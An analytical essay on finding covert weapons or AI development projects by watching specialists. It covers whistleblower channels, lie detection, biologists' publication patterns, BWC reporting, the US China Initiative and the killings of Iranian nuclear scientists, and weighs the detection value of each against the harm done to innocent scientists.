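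Under one proposed whistleblower programme, the government under inspection would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. All visits would last equally long, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Employees could read what their government had declared about their work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see, and then tell the inspectors if the declaration was wrong. An employee would only need to know that the declaration did not match their own work, not that a violation had occurred.

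A government might send the wrong people, or actors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking visitors against publications and social media, testing whether they know what their job requires, and asking whether the declared number of staff is normal for the work. Ordinary personnel signals would be used here to check a list rather than to discover a project.

Interviews could reveal a violation even if nobody interviewed intends to disclose it, because people who have to lie about the same events may contradict one another. Intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the suspected government's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

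Besides researchers, potential informants include construction workers, suppliers, security guards and accountants, who may know about an undeclared data centre. If a government wanted to tamper with monitoring equipment on AI chips, it would probably need specialists in hardware security. An academic in the field estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, so inspectors could plausibly give most of the leading ones a chance to talk.

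Scher puts whistleblowers first among eight ways to find or deter covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, rewards on the SEC model, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. An international judge could issue search warrants so inspectors could quickly visit a site an insider had named. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members request short-notice inspections that the host country cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

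Rewards and asylum also attract false reports. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. An AI office would also receive many tips, on a subject that is harder to assess, and Beri and Baker recommend giving it enough staff to handle them. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when independent evidence confirms a claim. The same caution should apply to asylum, as Curveball's case showed.

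Scher and Thiergart thought whistleblower programmes and interviews were "likely to be effective". A year later, Baker and colleagues called their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a project needs and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues' view is better supported, since nobody has tested such a programme against a government determined to defeat it.

### Lie detectors

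Lie detection is the most contentious of the proposals. Scher would sponsor research into it and use it to supplement other evidence when talking with researchers and officials. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. The CIA and the NSA already require polygraph tests, which record signs of stress such as pulse and sweating. However, Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening.

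Suppose inspectors tested 10,000 researchers, of whom 100 worked on a secret project and lied about it, and the machine flagged 80 per cent of the liars and 15 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 80 people from the project and 1,485 others, so about 95 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. Scher argues that even a weak signal could show inspectors where to look further. That is true if inspectors follow up by checking employment records, but much less so if the police interrogate the people flagged. The test would also probably be least accurate for people on the secret project, because their government could train them to pass it.

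### A government that expects betrayal

All these methods are much weaker against a government that prepares for them. It can hire people with a long record of loyalty and tell most of them little. If only 50 people on a project of 500 understood its purpose, the formula would give a 0.1 to 6 per cent chance of exposure over five years. In practice more people would guess its purpose, as they did at the Soviet germ weapons institutes. But guesses are weaker evidence than documents, and someone who is only guessing may decide that speaking out is not worth the risk.

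Asylum is attractive only to people who can get their families out. China already requires the relatives of some AI executives to get permission to travel, and a government with a secret to protect could refuse it. An insider could still claim asylum at the inspectors' building, but the spouse and children at home would face the consequences, and a reward would not change that. The inspectors also could not easily copy the SEC's system of paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, because a government that denies running a project is unlikely to pay a fine for it. Other treaty members would have to fund any reward.

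Inspectors can interview only people they know about. A government could leave the secret project's staff off its list and present hundreds of honest researchers who have nothing to reveal. Inspectors could work around this by asking these researchers where their former colleagues went. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews, to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. But an official in the room would frighten a potential whistleblower, as officials' presence did in Iraq.

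An intelligence service can contact people inside a project without the government's permission, but reaching them is very hard if there are only a few dozen and they live under guard and never travel. Their own security service could also pose as foreign inspectors to test them, and after a few such tests nobody would trust a genuine offer. Scher's idea of sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project, might discourage researchers from joining a real one, but it would add to this distrust.

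Even an agency that recruits an insider may not convince other countries, because it cannot show everyone the evidence and still protect its agent. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. The American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 show the risk.

Secrecy on this scale also has drawbacks for the government. Checks on staff can take months or years, and some of the best researchers would fail them or refuse to live under guard. According to a count cited by AI Frontiers, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and an American project might struggle to vet many of them. A project that accepts only people it can control would probably be slower and less capable, a serious problem if the aim is to overtake a rival.

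Fewer people will be in a position to speak out if AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and data centre maintenance staff. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could skip or undo that training, but whoever did so would know about the violation and could report it.

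## Could biologists be followed in the same way?

Biologists are much harder to follow than AI researchers or bomb designers, because far more people have the relevant training and nearly all of them use it for medicine, farming or basic research. A very large state programme might still show up in the movements of its people, although the Soviet Union hid one with tens of thousands of staff for years, partly by letting its scientists publish. A small programme probably would not show up. The Japanese police overlooked a handful of people in the religious group Aum Shinrikyo.

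### The size of the pool

Nobody keeps a register of people who could work on a biological weapon, so any figure is an estimate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 20,000 microbiologists and 35,000 biochemists and biophysicists, but those job titles leave out many medical researchers and university lecturers. American universities award more than 8,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, so if each graduate works for 30 years, about 240,000 people with these doctorates would be working in the United States alone. This estimate is crude because some graduates go abroad or leave science, and it leaves out technicians, whose manual skill may matter just as much.

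If 15 per cent of these 240,000 people drop out of view each year, the rate assumed earlier for AI researchers, an analyst would lose sight of 36,000 in a normal year. A secret project that recruited 100 of them would add 85, since the other 15 would have dropped out anyway. About one in 360 of those who dropped out of view would be on the project, compared with one in 16 in the AI example.

Known biological weapons programmes have varied greatly in size. Estimates for the Soviet programme range from about 30,000 people, for the Biopreparat network alone, to 60,000 or more. The American programme had about 3,900 at its peak in the Second World War. These totals include guards, builders and clerks. Aum Shinrikyo's biological work depended on a few people. A method that could detect the Soviet programme might therefore miss a group ten thousand times smaller.

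### Experience and teamwork

The pool of people to follow looks much smaller if general training in biology is not enough to make a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University's Schar School thinks policymakers wrongly apply a nuclear model, in which scarce materials are the main obstacle. In a podcast summarised by the Schar School (2024), she argued that knowledge is the bigger obstacle to making biological weapons, and that even a thorough understanding of civilian work with germs does not easily carry over to weapons work.

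Her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* adds that knowledge has to move between people. Success depends on how managers organise the work, whether teams share what they learn, and the social environment they work in. She finds these constraints in both the large American and Soviet programmes and the small ones of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy makes them worse, because people who are not allowed to talk to each other cannot pass on skills.

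If she is right, an analyst should look for teams rather than individuals. A microbiologist who changes jobs means very little, but an engineer, a microbiologist and an aerosol specialist who all move to the same obscure institute and stay for years mean more. Her argument also implies that a government can give outsiders less to notice by splitting the work among groups that never meet, but that those groups will probably make slower progress.

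In the 1980s, South Africa's military hid biological and chemical research inside front companies, so a scientist who left a university for one of them appeared to have taken a better-paid job in industry.

The evidence for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument has limits. Only a few programmes are known in enough detail to study, and most of them used techniques that are now decades old. Any that worked well and stayed hidden are missing from the evidence. Aum Shinrikyo could also have failed because its leaders managed it badly, regardless of what its scientists knew.

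Kathleen Vogel, who studies the sociology of science, has asked what happens to such skills when a programme ends. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, she discussed the fear that Soviet specialists would sell their expertise and called the ways this expertise might spread "poorly understood". Her 2006 article *Bioweapons proliferation* calls for measures of how tacit knowledge erodes with time. Surveys of Russian scientists' willingness to work abroad could not provide such measures, because a willing scientist may have lost the skill or may depend on colleagues who stayed behind.

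A watch list of people with direct experience of weapons work is short enough to follow, but it becomes less useful every year as their skills erode. A Soviet weapons scientist who was 40 in 1992 would be 74 in 2026, and may not have done the work for more than thirty years. A new programme could also train young scientists who have never been on the list.

### Are the skills getting easier to acquire?

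Other scholars think the barrier is already lower than it was. Revill and Jefferson argue that changes in science, particularly in information and communications technology, have partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

*BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports similar concerns from interviews with 53 diplomats and independent experts on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Some experts pointed out that the relevant capabilities had spread from large government programmes to universities and companies. Work that once needed a large plant may now need much less space and fewer people, so the number of staff at a site is a poorer guide to whether the site deserves attention. That would weaken personnel signals even if everyone on the team still had to be highly skilled.

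The best experimental evidence concerns beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025 to work, without a teacher, on separate tasks that stood in for stages of producing a virus. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials.

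The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps before failing.

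Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. The models dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, which would have made real work harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

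The trial partly supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Fewer than one beginner in fifteen completed the core tasks, so trained people still seem to be a useful sign. But 55 per cent of the internet-only group succeeded at growing human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos may pass on some manual skills that written instructions cannot, as Revill and Jefferson's argument would suggest.

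The trial excluded trained biologists, who are the people an analyst would have to watch. It therefore did not test whether AI helps a competent microbiologist do work that used to take a team. That question is probably more important for personnel signals, because if AI does help in this way, there will be fewer teams to notice.

### Soviet scientists who kept publishing

Western physicists who joined the Manhattan Project stopped publishing on fission, but Soviet biologists had a reason to keep publishing. Biopreparat claimed to be civilian, and a civilian institute that published nothing would have looked odd. Its scientists therefore published harmless work, for example on vaccines or the basic biology of microbes, and kept their weapons results in secret reports.

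This cover was easy to maintain because Biopreparat did some real civilian work, so its scientists had results to publish. Lev Sandakhchiev, the molecular biologist who ran the virus centre Vector, had a normal list of open publications. Some staff also travelled abroad. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes how Sergei Popov, a young chemist from Vector whose hosts took him for an ordinary visiting scientist, spent about six months in 1980 at a laboratory in Cambridge, England, learning techniques that he took back to Siberia.

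Cover publishing makes a group's silence much weaker evidence of secret work. Suppose that, because of it, only 12 per cent of groups on a secret project stop publishing, compared with 10 per cent of other groups. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, and a silence raises a 1 per cent suspicion to only about 1.2 per cent. The ratio for continued publication is 0.88 divided by 0.90, or about 0.98, so normal output hardly lowers the suspicion. Peierls could draw a conclusion from German lecture lists because Germany was not using them as cover. The same method would have wrongly cleared Vector, which did publish as cover.

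A better clue might have been too few papers for the number of staff. A civilian institute with 1,000 scientists might publish 500 papers a year. If only 15 per cent of them did publishable work, the total would be about 75. An analyst would need to know how many scientists worked there to notice the shortfall, and might estimate this from satellite pictures of laboratories and housing. Even then, a low total would have been weak evidence in the Soviet Union, where scientists in harmless fields also published little abroad and many institutes did secret work unrelated to germs.

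### Aum Shinrikyo's scientists

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a yoga group and had around 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Its earlier attempts to make biological weapons failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the group's chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the study draws on extensive interviews with important members, some of them on death row.

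People joined the group for religious reasons, and its leaders then gave technical jobs to those with useful degrees. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. A former chemistry student led the work on sarin, and other senior members had trained in medicine and physics. Endo had left research to join a religious movement, so his departure would not by itself have suggested a weapons project.

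Endo's training was not enough. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when presenting the study, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a properly trained chemist could follow a recipe more easily. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, although one group's failure does not show how a better-run group would have done.

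So many science graduates in one small sect, which also bought chemicals through its own companies, might have looked suspicious if anyone had put the facts together. The police had stronger reasons to investigate. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, disappeared with his wife and baby son, and a sect badge turned up in their flat. Members had murdered all three. But the local police force handling the case did not pursue the sect seriously, and officials were wary of interfering because Aum had gained legal status as a religious organisation that August.

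In June 1994 Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, and the police focused on an innocent resident who kept chemicals at home. Later that year investigators found traces of sarin by-products near an Aum compound. They were planning a large raid when the sect attacked the Tokyo subway.

Danzig and his colleagues judged the police pursuit lax. The police had information about who belonged to the group, since relatives and former members had been complaining publicly since 1989. But the complaints were about money, abuse and missing people, and the police did not connect them with weapons. They learned of the failed biological attacks mainly from members they arrested after the subway attack. Tracking biologists across Japan would have produced a very long list that included Endo, but a proper investigation of the Sakamoto murders might have stopped the group five years earlier.

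### What governments declare about their biologists

Members of the BWC already exchange some information that could help analysts follow biologists. In 1986 they agreed to exchange annual reports, called "confidence-building measures", meant to reduce suspicion. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists the four original subjects, two of which concerned scientists directly. Measure C covered how governments encouraged biologists to publish results related to the treaty, and measure D covered contacts between scientists, including exchanges for joint research.

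Measure D might have been the more useful of the two, because outsiders would find it harder to compile a record of who visited whom than a list of papers. Governments dropped it in 2011. The remaining forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publications, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

Participation has grown a great deal. A 2006 European Union paper criticized the low number of reports, only 33 to 45 a year, many of them incomplete. A record 113 governments reported in 2024, and 108 had reported for 2025 by 12 September of that year, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The treaty then had 189 members. In August 2025 the unit's chief told a meeting in Geneva that 35 members had never reported, down from 62 in 2020 (United Nations transcript).

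Few people use the reports. About 65 per cent of those filed in 2025 were open only to other governments. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled around 60 of the officials responsible for the forms. Of these, 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at another country's report, and 7 per cent said they did so regularly. The unit has four staff and no mandate to analyse the contents.

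The main weakness is that governments decide what to write and nobody checks it. The experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought that states were unlikely to report anything incriminating, and that lists of publications added little now that anyone can search the scientific literature online. The unit's chief described the reports as "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

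Russia's record is the clearest example. In the same 2025 meeting, its delegate said that Russia had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987. In the first years of the exchange, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme ever discovered, and Britain and the United States learned its details from Pasechnik, not from the forms. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs likewise states that China has reported every year since 1989, including on research publications. That record is consistent with full compliance, but a government hiding a weapons programme would have just as much reason to file on time.

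A missing report is not much more informative than a filed one. Officials told the unit that they lacked time, staff or the legal authority to demand information from other ministries, so a poor country is quite likely to file nothing even if it has no weapons programme. A rich country with a programme could easily fill in every form.

The reports could still be useful because they contain specific statements that other governments can check. If a government declares a defensive research programme at one institute, and its scientists' papers show a second institute doing the same work, other governments can ask why the second was not declared. Treaty members are obliged to consult each other about such concerns, but Shearer and colleagues found that few delegations had followed up on the reports in this way. Some of their interviewees wanted to replace the lists of papers with descriptions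 of research programmes and foreign collaborations. Others warned that longer reports would put governments off.

In August 2026, treaty members were still arguing about how to change the forms. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Russia wanted the group to consider proposals already made, including its own for reporting on military laboratories abroad. The group decides by consensus and has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027.

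## What does watching scientists cost?

The annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention take officials' time but hardly affect individual scientists. Other ways of tracking specialists have done serious harm. A US campaign against Chinese espionage led to charges against about two dozen academics, mostly over undisclosed ties to China, and frightened many others. In Iran, Israel has killed scientists whom it linked to nuclear weapons work, along with some of their relatives.

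Scientists who fear suspicion may also change research topics, avoid government forms or stop publishing, each of which makes the remaining evidence harder for analysts to interpret.

### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, report that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. It mostly targeted scientists of Chinese origin, and the most prominent complaint was that they had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants.

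Espionage cases were much rarer. In a progress report quoted by the USC US-China Institute, the Justice Department counted five economic espionage cases since the launch, and more than ten trade-secret cases with some alleged link to China. The example it chose, a case against two chip companies and several individuals over secrets belonging to the American chipmaker Micron, did not involve university research.

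Many of the best-known cases against academics were reduced or failed in court. *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) describes three outcomes from a single week. Two years later, an appeals court went further in one of those cases and reversed Feng "Franklin" Tao's conviction (Reuters, *US professor Feng 'Franklin' Tao wins reversal of conviction*).

| Academic | Main accusation | Outcome |
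|---|---|---|
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hiding ties to China from a grant agency | Prosecutors dropped all charges after a year |
| Anming Hu | Misleading NASA | Acquitted in September 2021 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | Hiding a part-time job at a Chinese university | Convicted on some charges; judges had overturned all of them by July 2024 |
| A materials scientist at Texas A&M | Defrauding NASA | Admitted false statements; 13 months in prison, already served, and a fine |
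| Mingqing Xiao, Southern Illinois University | Hiding a link to a Chinese university | Acquitted of that; a year's probation for not reporting a Chinese bank account |

The five are not a random sample, and two of them broke the law. But none of these charges was for espionage, and an acquittal did not undo the damage. After Chen's arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) also mentions Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, who took her own life in July 2024 after a long investigation.

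Supporters of a tough approach reply that the theft is real. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes an elaborate Chinese espionage system that includes insider theft and technology transfer disguised as collaboration, but it also accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and can be beneficial. Insiders do take secrets abroad, as Khan did from the Netherlands, but a scientist's origin is a very poor predictor of whether they will.

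Suppose that 15 per cent of a country's scientists share a foreign origin, that one scientist in 1,000 passes secrets to that foreign country, and that half of those who do are of that origin. About one in 300 scientists of that origin would then be guilty, so an investigator who suspected all of them would be wrong about 299 out of every 300. The legal study *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* found disparities suggesting that the US Justice Department might be prosecuting innocent Asian defendants far more often than others. It could not rule out that some of the disparity reflected real differences in offending. But even a difference as large as the one in the example above would not make origin a reliable ground for suspicion.

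Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's National Security Division, ended the Initiative in February 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, he maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but conceded that grouping them under one country's name had helped create the perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

The argument has since reopened. In September 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives voted 34 to 28 for a spending bill with accompanying language directing the department to restore the Initiative's policies. Samson reports that lawmakers had removed the language by January 2026, after 82 groups backed a letter of protest. In June, Seth (2026) reported in *‘China Initiative 2.0’* that lawyers and activists claimed the Trump administration was again stepping up its targeting of Chinese scientists.

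Robert Fisher, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, said most of the new investigations had not led to charges. According to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, another lawyer said the authorities had turned from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which was less visible but more effective. Their impressions are hard to check because investigations that never reach court leave few public records.

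### How many scientists were afraid?

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Xie and colleagues warn that the sample was not random and that the results probably exaggerate the Initiative's effect, because of who chose to answer and what respondents felt they ought to say. Two similar surveys gave consistent results but may share these biases.

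Scientists who think about leaving often stay, as the survey of Russian weapons scientists showed. Xie and colleagues tracked actual moves using the affiliations on 2.3 million papers. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning to China each year was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021, it was five to six times that level outside the life sciences. The Initiative can therefore explain only the last part of the rise, and far more scientists stayed than left.

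### Losing the evidence

Fear reduces what a government can learn about its own scientists. Among survey respondents who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of them feared legal liability for a mistake on the forms. Scientists disclose their foreign ties on those forms, so enforcing disclosure gave some of them a reason not to apply and so to disclose nothing. Olsen thought the department needed the trust of the communities that the Chinese government targets. A scientist approached by a foreign agent is less likely to tell officials who might treat the approach as grounds for suspicion.

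Scrutiny also affects whether scientists keep publishing. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had often written papers with colleagues in China with 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. It counted scientists as having left research after three years without a paper. The two groups left at the same rate until 2019, but by the end of 2021, 8 per cent of those who had worked with China had left, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the group that had worked with China and 64 per cent of those in it who left.

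The pandemic may explain part of the gap, because it cut off travel to China just as these scientists came under pressure. Whatever its cause, the gap weakens personnel signals. Suppose a foreign analyst looking for a secret American project thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular scientist has joined one, and that 60 per cent of those who join stop publishing. If the scientist stops publishing, that chance rises to about 11 per cent when 5 per cent of other scientists also stop, but to only about 7 per cent when 8 per cent do.

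The losses were heaviest in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences, the fields an analyst would most want to follow. Scientists who kept publishing became more likely to change topic. Chen, for example, moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. A reader who saw only that his semiconductor papers had stopped appearing might have guessed that he had joined a classified project.

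Other data show less damage. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that China's international collaborations had not declined in computer science, materials science, physics or engineering, where political pressure was strongest, but had declined in subjects such as nursing and psychology, where China was doing much more research at home. Both findings may be right, since some American scientists could have withdrawn while their Chinese colleagues found partners elsewhere. Scrutiny seems to have driven out or redirected a minority of scientists without closing the open literature.

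### Attacks on Iranian scientists

Iranian nuclear scientists face a much worse danger. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, assassins killed six of them before June 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012. Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, both leading figures in Iran's past weapons work, were killed in 2010. Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, killed in January 2012, was a commercial manager at the Natanz enrichment plant. In 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility for any of these killings.

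Israel claimed responsibility for the next killings. On 13 June 2025 it began a 12-day war against Iran, and its military said the opening wave had killed nine scientists. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had been killed (Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, 2025). The Israeli military published 11 names, and the Institute for Science and International Security found eight more in Iranian media, for a total of 19.

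Some of those killed may have had nothing to do with weapons work. The Institute could not link any of the eight to the weapons programme, but so little is public about them that this is weak evidence they were uninvolved. One was a specialist in artificial intelligence who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded, and another was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. One strike killed the 17-year-old son of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, an explosives specialist who was himself killed by a second strike 11 days later.

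Zarka said Israel had killed the scientists because they had personally helped to make a nuclear weapon, not because they knew physics. But IAEA head Rafael Grossi said on 17 June that his agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build one (Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*). Legal scholars disagreed about whether the scientists were lawful targets. Laurie Blank of Emory Law School thought outsiders could not judge without knowing what each person did and what intelligence Israel had.

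The list of targets grew in the war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Salem and Shalev (2026), in *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe*, describe the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, whose mother said he had died in an attack. They found little about him except a few research papers and a record as a doctoral student in nuclear engineering. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included people in laboratories, libraries and archives, and "the ranks that could replace them". After the 2025 strikes, Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, had asked whether physics students would be next.

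### What the killings did to the programme

Zarka said that the 2025 killings had set Iran back "by quite a number of years". As an Israeli official he had an interest in saying so, but the Institute makes a more detailed case. The 11 scientists on the Israeli list were 60 years old on average, and at least nine had worked on Amad, the weapons programme that Iran formally closed in 2003–04. Six knew about explosives and four about neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction at the right instant. The Institute argues that in such a secretive programme, probably only a few people knew how the parts were meant to fit together.

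However, Iran had prepared to lose people. In 2003 the programme's leaders agreed to write down everything they had done and to keep their staff together, according to minutes that Israeli agents later took from Tehran. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, expects the next generation of doctoral students to work out what the dead scientists knew. Israel destroyed a copy of the programme's archive in 2025, but there may be others.

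No one can separate the effect of the deaths from that of the bombing, which hit laboratories and enrichment plants in the same weeks. In April 2026 Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran at Sciences Po in Paris, estimated that Iran could still build a simple bomb within one to two years if the war stopped and its leaders decided to. Her estimate, made after both rounds of killings, supports the view that losing experienced people delays a programme without ending it, as Dennis argued about tacit knowledge in general.

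In Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, suggests that killing scientists could make their successors afraid and less willing to work on weapons. But Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warns that some scientists might sell their expertise to others, particularly if the government collapsed.

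### One list, two uses

Inspectors need a list of essential people, with each person's name, speciality and employer, to ask where someone has gone. An air force can use the same list to choose targets.

Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani's career shows how exposed a listed person can be. In 2007 the UN Security Council put him on a public sanctions list as a senior defence ministry scientist. He narrowly survived an assassination attempt, later ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, and died in the Israeli attack of June 2025. Israel had its own intelligence, including the Iranian archive it took in 2018, and nothing suggests that it needed the UN's list to find him. A public list might be more useful to a poorer or less capable attacker.

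Lists of specialists are also likely to include people with no part in a weapons programme. The Iranian leaders who met in 2003 planned to split the work into a covert part and an overt part that they could explain as ordinary research, and ten of the 11 scientists on the Israeli list held university posts. Their students and co-authors would appear in any search for Iranian nuclear expertise. In the earlier example of 1,050 research groups that stopped publishing, only 60 were on a secret project. An inspector who followed up all of them would waste much time on the other 990, but a government that arrested or bombed everyone on the list would be attacking mostly innocent people.

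A register of AI researchers under a future treaty would raise the same problem. Foreign governments could use it to decide whom to recruit, blackmail or kill. A researcher's own government could also use it to confine people. China already restricts foreign travel by important AI staff.

### Narrower measures

Defenders of monitoring can reply that most of this harm came from secret or one-sided watching, and that an agreement could limit itself to measures that are narrow, declared and reciprocal. A protected reporting channel, for example, relies on insiders coming forward, so no one has to follow thousands of innocent people. Reciprocal monitoring also gives each government a reason for restraint, since the other side is monitoring its scientists too.

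Olsen's changes in 2022 were a modest step in this direction. His division took closer control of cases about academic research and promised to weigh evidence of intent and each case's connection to security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an omission would generally avoid prosecution. These rules would probably have spared some academics a trial without much hindering the pursuit of actual spies.

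The reply is weaker where governments are enemies. The three Iranian nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025 were declared sites under IAEA safeguards. After that, a government may hesitate to declare its buildings, and even more to declare its people. Narrow measures also find less, because a state with a secret project will leave its staff off the register and may keep them away from any reporting channel.

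Copying names creates part of the danger, so inspectors could copy fewer. A government might declare how many people work at each site and in what roles, and let inspectors check identities there without keeping a list. This would make it harder to notice when one person disappears, but inspectors would not photocopy factory workers' personal files, as they did in Iraq in 1991.

In their own verification proposals, Baker and colleagues warn that lie detectors could be abused, and Scher gives the same warning about interviews. Scher suggests having the researcher's own country supervise the interviews, but that would not protect someone whose name and workplace had leaked from the register.
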